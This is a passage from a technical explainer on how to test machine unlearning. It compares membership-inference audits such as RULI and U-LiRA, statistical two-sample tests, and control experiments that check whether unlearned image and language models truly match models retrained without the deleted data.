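The central experiment compares RULI with U-LiRA on the two unlearning methods that had done best in earlier tests, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning. The second method sets a network's smallest weights to zero and then trains it further on the retain set. Naderloui and colleagues tuned both methods so that the unlearned models were about as accurate as retrained ones. They used two sets of targets. One was 600 random images from a single class, as in U-LiRA's original design, and the other was the mixture of 600 vulnerable and 600 protected images. The figures are averages over ten runs.

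| Unlearning method | Target samples | Attack | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: TPR at 1% FPR | Efficacy: accuracy | Efficacy: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | One class | U-LiRA | 50.2% | 0.5% | – | – |
| ℓ1-sparse | Mixture | U-LiRA | 55.7% | 1.6% | – | – |
| ℓ1-sparse | One class | RULI | 51.7% | 1.4% | 65.6% | 18.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Mixture | RULI | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
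| SCRUB | One class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% | – | – |
| SCRUB | Mixture | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% | – | – |
| SCRUB | One class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% | 65.1% | 7.0% |
| SCRUB | Mixture | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

On privacy, the choice of samples mattered more than the choice of attack. Changing only the samples raised U-LiRA's TPR against SCRUB from 1.1% to 8.6%. Also switching the attack from U-LiRA to RULI added another 3.2 percentage points. Against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the mixture.

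The comparison depends on how well Naderloui and colleagues reproduced U-LiRA, which they reimplemented from the published description. If U-LiRA's margin over guessing in the original paper was two to three times that of an attack scoring just under 55%, its accuracy against SCRUB must have been somewhere near 60%. The new version scored 53.8% on random images from one class. The two groups trained their classifiers differently and unlearned different numbers of images, which may explain the difference, but it is still unclear whether RULI was compared with a version of U-LiRA as strong as the original.

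RULI's advantage over population attacks is much clearer. Naderloui and colleagues ran RULI and a population attack on the same vulnerable images with the same shadow models. RULI's TPR at 1% FPR was on average 11.9 times the population attack's on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 times on CIFAR-100.

Neither method came close to imitating retraining on efficacy. The adversary guessed correctly 81.1% of the time against ℓ1-sparse unlearning, an advantage of 0.62. The same method looked nearly perfect on privacy, where the adversary's accuracy was 54.4%. SCRUB was harder to tell from retraining but leaked much more.

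### How the two measures can diverge

Part of the gap between 81.1% and 54.4% may come from a difference in samples. In the mixture, the privacy figures cover only the vulnerable images, while the efficacy figures appear to cover the protected ones too. In the rows for one class, both measures use the same images, and the gap is smaller but still large. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning, accuracy there was 65.6% on efficacy and 51.7% on privacy.

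The remaining difference must come from the reference curves, because one measure compares Unlearned with Out and the other compares it with Held-out. The invented mean scores below show how an unlearning algorithm could fail on either measure alone or on both.

| Image (invented scores) | Unlearned | Out | Held-out | Efficacy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat in snow | −2.6 | −0.2 | −2.3 | Fails | Passes |
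| Badly lit lorry | −1.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | Fails | Fails |
| Half-hidden deer | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | Passes | Fails |

The cat is like the earlier example, in which the algorithm lowers the scores of similar cats whether or not the model trained on them. With the lorry, the algorithm removed too little. The original model had memorised the image, and the unlearned model still recognises it better than a model that was never trained on it.

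The algorithm makes two errors on the deer, and they cancel. It lowers the scores of deer in general, but it also leaves some memory of this one in the model, so this deer's score is exactly what retraining would have produced. An adversary in the privacy game can still identify it, because other deer that the model never trained on now have much lower scores.

In all three cases, the two measures can differ only as far as Out and Held-out do. In terms of total variation distance,

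|TV(Unlearned, Out) − TV(Unlearned, Held-out)| ≤ TV(Out, Held-out)

The right-hand side is zero if the algorithm changes the model's behaviour only on the forget set. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning in the one-class experiment, the advantages were 0.31 and 0.03. If the privacy attack was close to the best possible, the distance between Out and Held-out was at least about 0.28.

Other figures from the same researchers suggest that ℓ1-sparse unlearning does change the model broadly. On vulnerable images that the model was supposed to keep, a retrained model was 96.2% accurate, compared with 70.1% for a model unlearned with SCRUB and 45.1% for one unlearned with the ℓ1-sparse method. An algorithm that erases memorised images whether or not their removal was requested would score well on privacy and badly on efficacy. The researchers first attributed the low accuracy to the large number of weights set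 to zero, but when they zeroed far fewer, accuracy on these images changed by only one or two percentage points. The further training after the zeroing may be responsible instead.

### A vision transformer and two small language models

The CIFAR networks were trained only on the data under test. For larger models, Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned networks that others had already trained. For these models, "never trained on" means only that the sample was absent from the fine-tuning data.

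The first was a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, which they fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet for two passes through the data. On efficacy, the adversary's accuracy was at least 66% against ℓ1-sparse unlearning and at least 71% against SCRUB, whichever samples it played on. So SCRUB was the easier of the two to tell from retraining here, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result for the mixture. Privacy leakage on canaries was lower but still visible:

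| Unlearning method | Population attack: accuracy | Population attack: TPR at 1% FPR | RULI: accuracy | RULI: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 54.7% | 0.8% | 57.0% | 6.3% |
| SCRUB | 56.2% | 1.0% | 63.6% | 10.9% |

A tester who ran only the population attack would have concluded that neither method exposed anyone with confidence.

For text, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-small and Pythia-70m on 15,000 records from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The targets were 1,000 sequences of seven tokens (words or parts of words). RULI used 60 shadow models and scored each sequence by the model's error on it. One unlearning method combined gradient ascent on the target sequences with ordinary training on the rest. The other, negative preference optimisation, trained the model to give the target sequences less probability than a frozen copy of the original did.

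In the efficacy experiment, the adversary's accuracy reached 90% for Pythia-70m. In the privacy experiment, its highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 54%, against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. Neither experiment used canaries, so choosing the sequences more carefully might have raised these figures.

### How far the results carry

Unlearning methods are sensitive to their settings. When Naderloui and colleagues applied their CIFAR-10 settings to CIFAR-100 with one fewer unlearning step, TPR at 1% FPR rose to 24.5%. A figure such as 11.8% therefore describes SCRUB as they tuned it, and another team could get a noticeably different number with the same algorithm.

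The classifiers may also have been unusually easy to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 models in the standard way for such experiments and found that error was 71 times higher on test images than on training images, a sign of heavy memorisation. After they added common countermeasures, such as stronger random alterations of the training images, LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Also starting from a pretrained network reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on test images improved each time. Privacy leakage after unlearning would probably shrink too, because the models would hold less memorised information to remove. Efficacy may not improve in the same way, because an algorithm can still push a sample's score far below the level that retraining would give.

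RULI has had few independent checks. Sun and colleagues compared it with six other attacks on image classifiers and found that RULI and LiRA performed best in most settings. But the models in that comparison were fully retrained, so it did not test whether RULI can tell inexact unlearning from retraining. Fu and colleagues, who include four of RULI's creators, have since turned to the before-and-after attack described earlier, which is a different test rather than a stronger version of RULI. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses U-LiRA, with 128 shadow models, and calls it the strongest per-sample attack on unlearning to date. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment behind the 81.1% figure.

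The largest gap is between these models and the ones people use. Pythia-70m has 70 million weights, and seven tokens are about half a sentence. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that per-sample attacks are practical for production language models, because each shadow model requires another training run. They also question whether membership is the right thing to measure there, since a large model can reveal private information in ways that a test for particular training sequences would miss. The PaLM 2 experiment shows one way to reduce the computation: fine-tune a single large model many times on a small dataset. This method can test the unlearning of fine-tuning data, but not of anything the model learned during its original training.

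## What it shows when the adversary wins

RULI's adversary recognised ℓ1-sparse unlearning on CIFAR-10 81.1% of the time, far above the 50% baseline. A reliable win like this refutes the claim that the algorithm reproduces retraining on the tested samples at the tested settings. (It refutes a certificate only if the success rate is above the ceiling that the certificate sets.)

When the adversary wins, the unlearned model may still remember the images, but the win can have other causes. Suppose a retrained model gives the white cat in snow a confidence of about 0.40. The adversary can win because the unlearned model gives it 0.85, which suggests leftover memory. It can also win because the unlearned model gives it 0.02, because that model's confidence in all cats has collapsed, or because the tester trained the retrained model for fewer steps than the original. The adversary's success rate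 may be the same in each case, so finding the cause takes further measurements.

The adversary can also win for two reasons already mentioned. The samples alone may reveal the answer, and an adversary that has the original model can rerun a deterministic unlearning algorithm and look for a match.

### Forgetting too much

*Over-forgetting* means making a model worse on a sample than if it had never trained on it. *FaLW* (2026) defines it with a tolerance τ:

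unlearned model's confidence in the correct label < retrained model's confidence − τ

With a tolerance of 0.10, the cat is over-forgotten if its confidence falls below 0.30.

Algorithms that use only the forget set are especially prone to this. One such algorithm trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels, for example labelling the cat a lorry. Each step lowers the score for "cat" by an amount proportional to the model's current confidence in "cat". These reductions shrink as the confidence falls, but they are still substantial at 0.40. Nothing in the forget set indicates that a retrained model would have that confidence, so the algorithm keeps lowering the score.

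An over-forgotten sample can still stand out and so reveal that someone asked for its removal. But the model no longer behaves as if it had been trained on that sample, and more unlearning would make the sample stand out more.

The terminology is not settled. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) uses "over-unlearning" for damage to retained data near a forgotten class. It measures the damage on slightly altered copies of the forgotten samples and compares against the original model with the forgotten class masked out, not against a retrained model.

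The adversary's success rate doesn't show in which direction the unlearned model differs from the retrained one, so the tester has to look at the scores. Accuracy figures from Naderloui and colleagues give a rough idea of the direction. The table shows the unlearned model's accuracy minus the retrained model's, in percentage points.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10, forget set | CIFAR-10, new images | CIFAR-100, forget set | CIFAR-100, new images |
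|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | −2.0 | −2.4 | +15.3 | −1.1 |
| SCRUB | +5.5 | −1.1 | +25.8 | −2.5 |
| GA+ | +7.1 | −6.5 | +31.3 | −4.3 |
| NegGrad+ | +21.5 | −5.0 | +29.3 | −9.0 |

In seven of the eight cases, the unlearned model labelled more of the forget set correctly than the retrained model did, although it was worse on new images. General damage to the model would have lowered accuracy on both, so the most likely explanation is that these seven models retained information about some of the forget set.

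The exception is ℓ1-sparse unlearning on CIFAR-10, which was about two points worse on both. With forget sets of a few hundred images, a gap that small could be chance. But the adversary recognised this method 81.1% of the time, so errors in opposite directions probably cancel out in the average. The tester should check the direction of the error for each sample.

### Changes across the whole model

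An unlearning algorithm can also change a model's behaviour on samples the model never trained on. Naderloui and colleagues tested for this on 12 random images from class 5 of CIFAR-10, using 90 shadow models. For each image, they plotted Out scores, from models before any unlearning, and Held-out scores, from models that had unlearned different images. The two sets of scores differed clearly for all 12 images with ℓ1-sparse unlearning, GA+ and NegGrad+, but looked similar when the challenger retrained from scratch instead.

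The retraining case serves as a control, and it suggests that the unlearning algorithms caused the differences, not the removal of data. It also gives some support to Game 3's shortcut of using the original model's outputs when the coin lands tails. The scores from before unlearning came from models trained on the forget set, and if that mattered much, retraining would also have produced a visible difference. But 12 images are a small sample, and the comparison relies on plots.

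For any one sample, the tester can split the difference between the average scores into two parts:

Unlearned − Out = (Held-out − Out) + (Unlearned − Held-out)

The first part is the change that unlearning causes even when the model never trained on the sample, and the second is the sample's own trace. In the earlier invented example, the white cat had average scores of −2.6 for Unlearned, −0.2 for Out and −2.3 for Held-out. Its difference of −2.4 consists of −2.1 from the general change and only −0.3 from the cat's own trace. The badly lit lorry scored −1.0, −3.0 and −3.0, so its difference of +2.0 comes entirely from its trace. An adversary wins on both images, but only the win on the lorry is evidence of leftover memory.

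This control works because all three scores belong to the same photograph. A tester with only one unlearned model must compare different photographs, so the choice of photographs matters. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) studies "collateral forgetting", where unlearning damages predictions that retraining would have preserved. For linear regression, it proves that the damage is greatest on retained examples that resemble the forgotten one in the model's internal representation. Held-out photographs of lorries would therefore be a poor control for a forgotten photograph of a cat.

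### A reference trained differently

Sometimes the difference comes from the retrained models. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, demonstrate this with statistical tests in place of an adversary. A two-sample test takes one collection of outputs from unlearned models and another from retrained models, and checks whether both could have come from the same distribution. One version works as follows:

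1. The tester chooses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two outputs. It is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for very different ones.
2. The tester computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.
3. The tester pools the outputs, deals them at random into two new collections and computes the distance again, many times over.
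4. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

The researchers also tested the looser standard used in certified unlearning with the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of P(T) − e^ε × Q(T) over all sets T of outputs. This divergence is zero in both directions exactly when the certified bound holds with δ = 0.

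They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data and unlearned ten random images with simplified versions of four methods. They also included two controls trained from scratch without the ten images. "Retrained-less" trained for five passes instead of ten, and "Retrained-batch" processed 256 images at a time instead of 128. Each test compared 500 models of each kind, and they repeated it ten times. The table shows how often they rejected each hypothesis. The last column is for a third test, described below.

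| Procedure | Same distribution as retraining (MMD) | Within ε = 0.1 of retraining (hockey-stick) | At least as close to retraining as to the original (MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained-less | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained-batch | 100% | 40% | 0% |

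Both controls failed the strict test every time, though neither had ever seen the ten images. Retrained-less also failed the looser test every time, while the method that trains on random labels always passed it. By the looser test, then, a model that had trained on the images matched a retrained model better than one that had never seen them.

With enough models, a test will detect any difference, however small, so a rejection rate of 100% does not mean that an adversary would win every round. Suppose unlearning shifts a normally distributed score by a fifth of its standard deviation. Comparing the average scores of 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models would detect the shift nearly 90% of the time, but an adversary that sees one score could guess correctly only about 54% of the time.

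Some difference may also be unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the outcome of unlearning depends on the original model's training path. In its experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, small differences between random seeds grew as unlearning continued. Ribero and colleagues cite its theoretical result that gradient-based algorithms cannot match retraining if they ignore this path. If a difference is unavoidable, a rejection is expected, and the tester learns more from the size of the difference than from the rejection itself.

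### Comparing retrained models with each other

Ribero and colleagues suggest a better null hypothesis, the claim that a test is designed to reject. Under theirs, the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained by *some* procedure on the retain set. Nobody has a practical test for this yet. The permitted procedures would also need limits, because a procedure that stops before the first training step produces a useless model that was never trained on the forget set.

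A tester can play the guessing game between two groups of retrained models. If both groups used the same settings, the adversary should win about half the rounds, and a higher rate points to a fault in the set-up. If the groups used different but reasonable settings, the success rate shows how often the adversary can win when the difference is harmless. For example, if the adversary wins 65% of rounds when the groups differ only in training time, then winning 66% against an unlearning algorithm is weak evidence that the model retains any of the data it was meant to forget.

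*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that results typically vary more between original models trained with different seeds than between repeated unlearning runs on one original. If a tester unlearns a single original model 500 times, the unlearned models may cluster around that original, while 500 retrained models spread out more widely. The adversary could then win by recognising the cluster. Training a new original model for each run avoids this.

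### Closer to the original or to the retrained model

The third test in the table compares two distances. Its null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

and rejecting it means that the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. Both controls passed every time, as did the random-label method. Fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening always failed. (The researchers caution that their simplified versions are no basis for ranking the methods.)

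This relative test removes the false alarms, but it misses some real failures. Suppose the original model gives the white cat a confidence of 0.97 and a retrained model gives it 0.40. If the test compares averages, an unlearned model that gives the cat 0.02 passes, although it has over-forgotten the cat. An unlearned model that gives it 0.65 also passes, although it has kept more than 40% of the extra confidence that came from training. If the original model barely memorised the cat and gives it 0.42, leaving that model unchanged fails the test, although the error is only 0.02. The test works best alongside a measure of how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one.

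Internal representations may provide a finer comparison. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the representations in unlearned models with those in a population of retrained models. The remaining differences tended to lie along particular directions related to retraining instead of spreading out evenly. Random variation between training runs would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the pattern is some evidence that the algorithms did only part of what retraining does. The paper also found these differences in some models whose outputs suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

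### A game with three answers

In the game of Fu and colleagues, the adversary sees the outputs of both the original and the unlearned model, and has to say whether a sample was never seen, unlearned or retained. Their attack gives a small neural network the model's confidence in the correct label before and after unlearning. Against retraining on Tiny ImageNet, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 83.3% for running ordinary membership inference on each model separately. The separate attacks classify a sample as retained if it looks like training data in both models, never seen if it looks like training data in neither, and unlearned if it looks like training data only in the original. Because they make separate errors, they sometimes imply that a sample joined the training data during unlearning, which is impossible.

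The attack succeeds even against retraining, so a win in this game is not evidence of leftover memory. If the model's confidence in an unlearned photograph drops from 0.98 to 0.40, the adversary can identify the photograph from the drop because the model forgot it. The adversary's mistakes, however, can be evidence of leftover memory.

The researchers report an F1 score for each group, which is high only if the adversary finds most of the group's samples and is usually right when it assigns a sample to that group. For retraining on Tiny ImageNet, the scores were 94% for never-seen samples, 91% for unlearned ones and 93% for retained ones. For gradient ascent, they were 97%, 78% and 74%. The adversary rarely confused never-seen samples with the others, so most of its mistakes must have been between unlearned and retained samples. Leftover memory of the unlearned samples would produce this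 result, but gradient ascent could also have disturbed the retained samples so much that they looked unlearned. The F1 scores can't separate these explanations. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100 but not on CINIC-10.

An adversary with only the unlearned model can also try to classify each sample as retained, unlearned or never seen. According to Fu and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues tried this briefly and found that retained samples were easy to identify, but unlearned and never-seen samples were indistinguishable. "Indistinguishable" is probably too strong, since U-LiRA separated those two groups better than chance. Still, if unlearned samples look much more like never-seen samples than like retained ones, the model has lost most of what it gained by training on them.

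The third group also showed a side effect. An ordinary membership inference attack recognised more of the retained samples after retraining. Fu and colleagues found a rise of 2.8 to 15.0 percentage points in every combination of five unlearning methods and three datasets. They suggest that the model fits the remaining data more closely once the forget set is gone. These figures don't include false alarms, so part of the rise could be because the attack had become more likely to label any sample as training data. Because the rise also occurred with retraining, a win on retained samples doesn't show whether the forgotten data survived.

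### Reading a win

The table lists what the controls may show when the adversary wins reliably. Several patterns can occur together, and they may differ between samples.

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The adversary also wins between models retrained with identical settings, or without using the model's output | The set-up is faulty, and the win is not evidence about unlearning |
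| It wins only when it can also see the original model | The change reveals the deletion, which can happen even with perfect retraining |
| It wins about as often between models retrained with different reasonable settings | The difference is no larger than ordinary training choices produce |
| Unlearned and Held-out scores match, but both differ from Out | The algorithm changed the model generally, with no visible trace of the sample itself |
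| The Unlearned score is below both Out and Held-out | The algorithm over-forgot the sample, which may reveal that it was unlearned |
| The Unlearned score is above both Out and Held-out | The model probably still remembers the sample |
| The unlearned models are closer to the original than to the retrained models, and those two differ clearly | The algorithm removed too little of the forget set's influence |

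## What it shows when the adversary does no better than chance

Suppose an adversary plays 4,000 rounds of Game 3 against an unlearned model and wins 50.4% of them. This supports only the claim that this adversary, with these queries, samples and rounds, found no difference between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the data. Given sampling error, its true success rate could be nearly 52%, and a better adversary might have won far more often.

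Indistinguishability is a claim about every adversary, and a failure rules out only the one that played.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of adversary can matter in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. They trained small models to produce coloured shapes, using every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes once, and then retrained without each combination in turn. An evaluator had to detect from 1,020 outputs that a given combination was missing. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately succeeded less than 10% of the time, while one that counted combinations succeeded 99.9% of the time on the same outputs. Leaving out the red circle hardly changes the number of red things or circles, so separate counts barely reveal that it is missing.

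### A proof, or a test with enough power

Only a proof can cover every adversary. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) interprets the certified bound in terms of hypothesis tests. Each set of models in the bound is a rejection region, meaning the models that some auditor would reject as not retrained. The bound covers every such region, while playing the game with one adversary checks only one region.

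Without a proof, the tester can still show that the test had power, meaning a good chance of detecting a failure if there was one. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, give an example of a test with no power. They taught small language models invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, then applied several unlearning methods at many settings, producing 820 unlearned models. To screen a model, they ranked its losses on the four forgotten facts together with its losses on similar facts that no model had learned. If the forgotten facts have the lowest losses, the model still remembers them.

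With four never-learned facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight facts have the lowest losses, so even a model that has forgotten nothing gets a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. But the researchers tested up to 20 models at a time and corrected for multiple testing, so a model failed only if its p-value was below about 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This meant that none of the 820 models could fail. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and 498 of the same 820 models failed.

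### Controls with a known answer

The simplest way to check an adversary's power is to run it on the original model, before any unlearning, as a positive control. In Game 3, the challenger answers with the original model when the coin lands heads, and the rest of the game stays the same. The original model was trained on the target samples, so a capable adversary should win well over half the rounds.

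The tester has to refit the adversary for this control, treating "do nothing" as the unlearning algorithm. Suppose an adversary was fitted to scores near −2.6 for models that unlearned the white cat and near −0.2 for models that never trained on it. An untouched model might give the cat a score of +3. The adversary would then guess "never trained" and lose, even though +3 is far from the score of a model that never trained on the cat. RULI already records the scores needed for refitting, because it scores the target samples before unlearning them.

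A retrained model serves as the negative control, since the adversary should not beat chance against it. The success rates below are invented.

| Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model | What the score for the unlearned model means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 51% | Unlearning removed most of what this adversary can detect |
| 52% | 50% | 51% | Almost nothing, because an untouched model scores about the same |
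| 85% | 64% | 51% | The comparison is faulty, so 50% is the wrong target |

*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) reports a real case like the last row. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. A membership score on the retrained models should not separate those 200 texts from other unseen ones, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. On BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, it was 0.257 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. An unlearning method that scored 0.5 there would have behaved quite differently from retraining. The comparison texts came from a different pool than the 200 removed texts. When the researchers replaced them with unused texts from the same pool as the 200, the AUC for Qwen rose to 0.523.

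On a collection of scientific papers, the comparison passed this check for Llama. The researchers then also required that an unlearned model's loss on the forget set rise by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, that its loss on the retain set stay nearly constant, and that its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rise by no more than 10%. None of the three methods they tried met all the conditions at any setting. Some models passed when judged only by the membership score, although unlearning had badly damaged their performance on retained texts.

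An adversary that recognises an untouched model, where unlearning has failed completely, may still miss a partial failure. Luo and colleagues studied this with requests to delete two records out of 16, looking for the linear score that responded most strongly to the requested deletion and least to any other. When the other deletions involved two entirely different records, the best score responded to them at most 14% as strongly as to the requested one. When they also included deletions of only one of the two requested records, that figure rose to 43%. A score that looks specific to the requested deletion in all-or-nothing comparisons can therefore still respond substantially to a partial deletion.

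Testers can use graded controls to find how small a failure they would detect. Yang and Yeung mixed the weights of the original and retrained models in different proportions and found that models passed more often as the retrained share grew. A tester could also deliberately unlearn only half of the forget set. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) includes a similar check. Its audit, which ranks a model's loss on each forgotten sample among the losses of shadow models that never trained on that sample, detected deliberate violations of forgetting.

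### Deletions that leave nothing to see

Sometimes the positive control fails because the original model barely memorised the data. No adversary can then tell the original model from a retrained one using the outputs the game provides, so an unlearning algorithm that does nothing passes the test.

Luo and colleagues looked for such cases using exact retraining. They took image classifiers pretrained on a large general collection, trained them further on photographs of cats and dogs or of aircraft, and retrained with one photograph left out at a time, training 502 models in all. To detect a deletion, they compared the model that had never seen a photograph with models that had, using up to 512 dimensions of the network's last hidden layer. They detected the deletion of a Great Pyrenees photograph with each of the ten numbers of dimensions they tried, from 36 to 512, but missed the deletion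 of an American bulldog photograph with all ten. Retraining guaranteed that the bulldog photograph had no influence on the model, so faulty unlearning can't explain the miss.

Each photograph had only one retrained model, and another retraining run might have given a different result for the bulldog. A single photograph among thousands was also unlikely to have much effect on a network that already recognised dogs.

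But a large forget set can also leave almost no trace. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained models to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks from five years of data, then retrained them without one of the years. Across 3,200 such pairs, the year of the COVID crash, 2020, left the largest trace for every type of model, while calmer years left almost none. One model that never trained on 2020 still ranked that year's stocks by volatility with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for a model that had. When Ye compared the two models on individual stretches of the deleted data, the model that had trained on the data had the lower error in at most 69% of cases, where chance is 50%.

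Ye measures the separation between the two groups of models as

d′ = (mean loss of retrained models − mean loss of original models) / pooled standard deviation

where each loss is an average over the deleted data. If both groups' losses follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible success rate from a single loss is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 60% for a d′ of 0.5, 69% for 1 and 84% for 2. These are the success rates against a company that has unlearned nothing, so a tester who knows d′ can tell beforehand whether the game is worth playing with this score. Ye warns that an audit that finds nothing may reflect "insufficient detection power".

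An invisible deletion can be harmless. If the original model already treats the bulldog as a retrained model would, its outputs reveal nothing about the bulldog, and by the standard of Game 3 there is nothing to fix. But in that case a regulator cannot use the game to check whether the company carried out the deletion. Choosing highly memorised samples, as RULI does, helps researchers test an algorithm, but it does not help with a particular deletion request, because the request determines which data to delete.

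### Inputs that the game never queries

Game 3 queries each model on the target samples themselves. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked at slightly altered copies. An unlearned model may treat the original photograph as a retrained model would and yet recognise altered copies that a retrained model gets wrong. They call this residual knowledge, and measure it as

residual knowledge = Pr[unlearned model labels an altered copy correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels it correctly]

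A ratio above 1 suggests that some trace of the photograph remains detectable in slightly altered copies. The researchers unlearned half of one CIFAR-10 class and made 100 noisy copies of each forgotten image. Over 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge even when the changes were too small for a person to notice. In a smaller experiment with five classes, one unlearning method and retraining had similar error rates on the forget set (7.0% and 8.3%), but the method's ratio stayed above 1 on the altered copies.

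The comparison lacks one control, a ratio between two retrained models. Such models would also disagree about some altered copies, as Jordan's networks did about image 776, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between retrained models.

Hsu and colleagues also ask what a certificate guarantees about altered inputs. Searching for a revealing alteration is a computation on the model, and an (ε, δ) bound on two models also holds for the results of any computation on them. An adversary therefore can't use altered inputs to raise its average success rate above the certificate's ceiling. In their first proposition, which covers the exceptions that δ allows, the altered input found for a particular model is at least e^(2ε) times likelier under one procedure than under the other with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε). That probability is about 21% when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. It should be read as an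 upper limit, because two identical distributions also satisfy the (ε, δ) bound and no input can separate them.

The second proposition is that disagreement near a sample is inevitable in high dimensions. It treats images as points on a sphere of radius 1 and assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of the sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is very close to any region that covers half of it. For CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers, more than 99.9999% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of such a region. Almost every image would then have a close neighbour on which the models disagree.

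The result depends heavily on its assumption. Two good classifiers agree on most photographs, although photographs occupy only a tiny part of the sphere. The geometry would also apply to two retrained models that met the assumption, so disagreement alone is not evidence of leftover memory. The measured ratios are better evidence, and a tester can collect them with little extra work by adding altered copies of the target samples to the queries.

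The choice of people or images to test can also hide a difference. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) examined how much age influenced a model that predicts income. Age looked only moderately important overall, but it dominated the predictions for people under 40. An adversary that samples the whole population could miss a trace confined to one group.

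### The same fact in different words

Language models raise a similar problem, because text can express one fact in many ways. A model that no longer completes a sentence from the forget set may still answer a question about the same fact.

Yang and Yeung measured how often this happens. They trained nine small language models from five families with five random seeds each, for 45 cases in total. For each case, they also trained a retrained model without the four facts to be forgotten. They compared the unlearned models with it on the wordings used in training, as researchers commonly do, and tested the same facts in new wordings.

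Models that matched well on the trained wordings still knew the facts. On the new wordings, their loss averaged 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a correct answer being about 17 times as probable. Differences between retraining runs are a less likely explanation. When the researchers retrained again, the loss changed by less than 0.93 nats for 90% of the facts in the typical model family, though the figure was 2.92 in the noisiest family.

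Gradient ascent and other unlearning methods that train on particular sentences mostly suppressed those sentences, and 77–87% of the models they produced failed a test on new wordings. Methods that edit the weights directly made models forget the facts across wordings but did more damage to their knowledge of the facts they were supposed to keep.

An adversary in Game 3 that queries only the original sentences would miss all this. The tester should therefore hold back some wordings that neither the unlearning algorithm nor the adversary's designer has seen. The facts here were invented, with only four to forget in each case, so the size of the gap may be different on real data.

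### What matching outputs leaves open

In Guo and colleagues' linear model, rounding an output could hide a trace left in the weights. Weights can also contain traces when the outputs match a retrained model's exactly for every possible input, as the last layer of a classifier shows. In Luo and colleagues' pet experiment, the last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, which the final layer combines into scores for 37 breeds. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the scores, and these differences depend on just 36 directions in the 512-dimensional space. Changing the 512 numbers only along the other 476 directions doesn't alter any prediction.

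Real traces can lie outside the 36 directions. For 7.8% of the photographs, the researchers detected the deletion only after looking beyond them. One of these photographs showed an English cocker spaniel, and they first detected its deletion at 256 dimensions. But from 384 dimensions upwards, the false alarms for this image exceeded their 5% limit.

Further training can reveal a difference that a model's outputs don't show. Hsu and colleagues retrained unlearned CIFAR-10 models on the forget set and counted how many passes the models needed to return to within 5% of the original model's loss. A model that had never trained on the images needed about 17 passes. A model unlearned with NegGrad+ needed only one, although its accuracy and its resistance to a simple membership attack were within 2.7 percentage points of the retrained model's on average. Someone who only queries the model may never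 notice this difference, but someone who downloads the weights can quickly recover the lost performance.

Sun and colleagues argue more generally that evading membership inference does not imply forgetting. They prove that unlearned samples are positioned differently in a network's feature space from samples it never trained on. This result can't hold for retraining, because a retrained model never trained on the unlearned samples either. It must therefore depend on how inexact unlearning methods work.

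Passing an output test is also easier than achieving the goal behind it. In 12 of 45 cases, a model that Yang and Yeung had altered only at its output passed all their output-based tests with its knowledge intact. They therefore limit their conclusions to methods that were not designed to pass the tests.

### When nobody can train the retrained model

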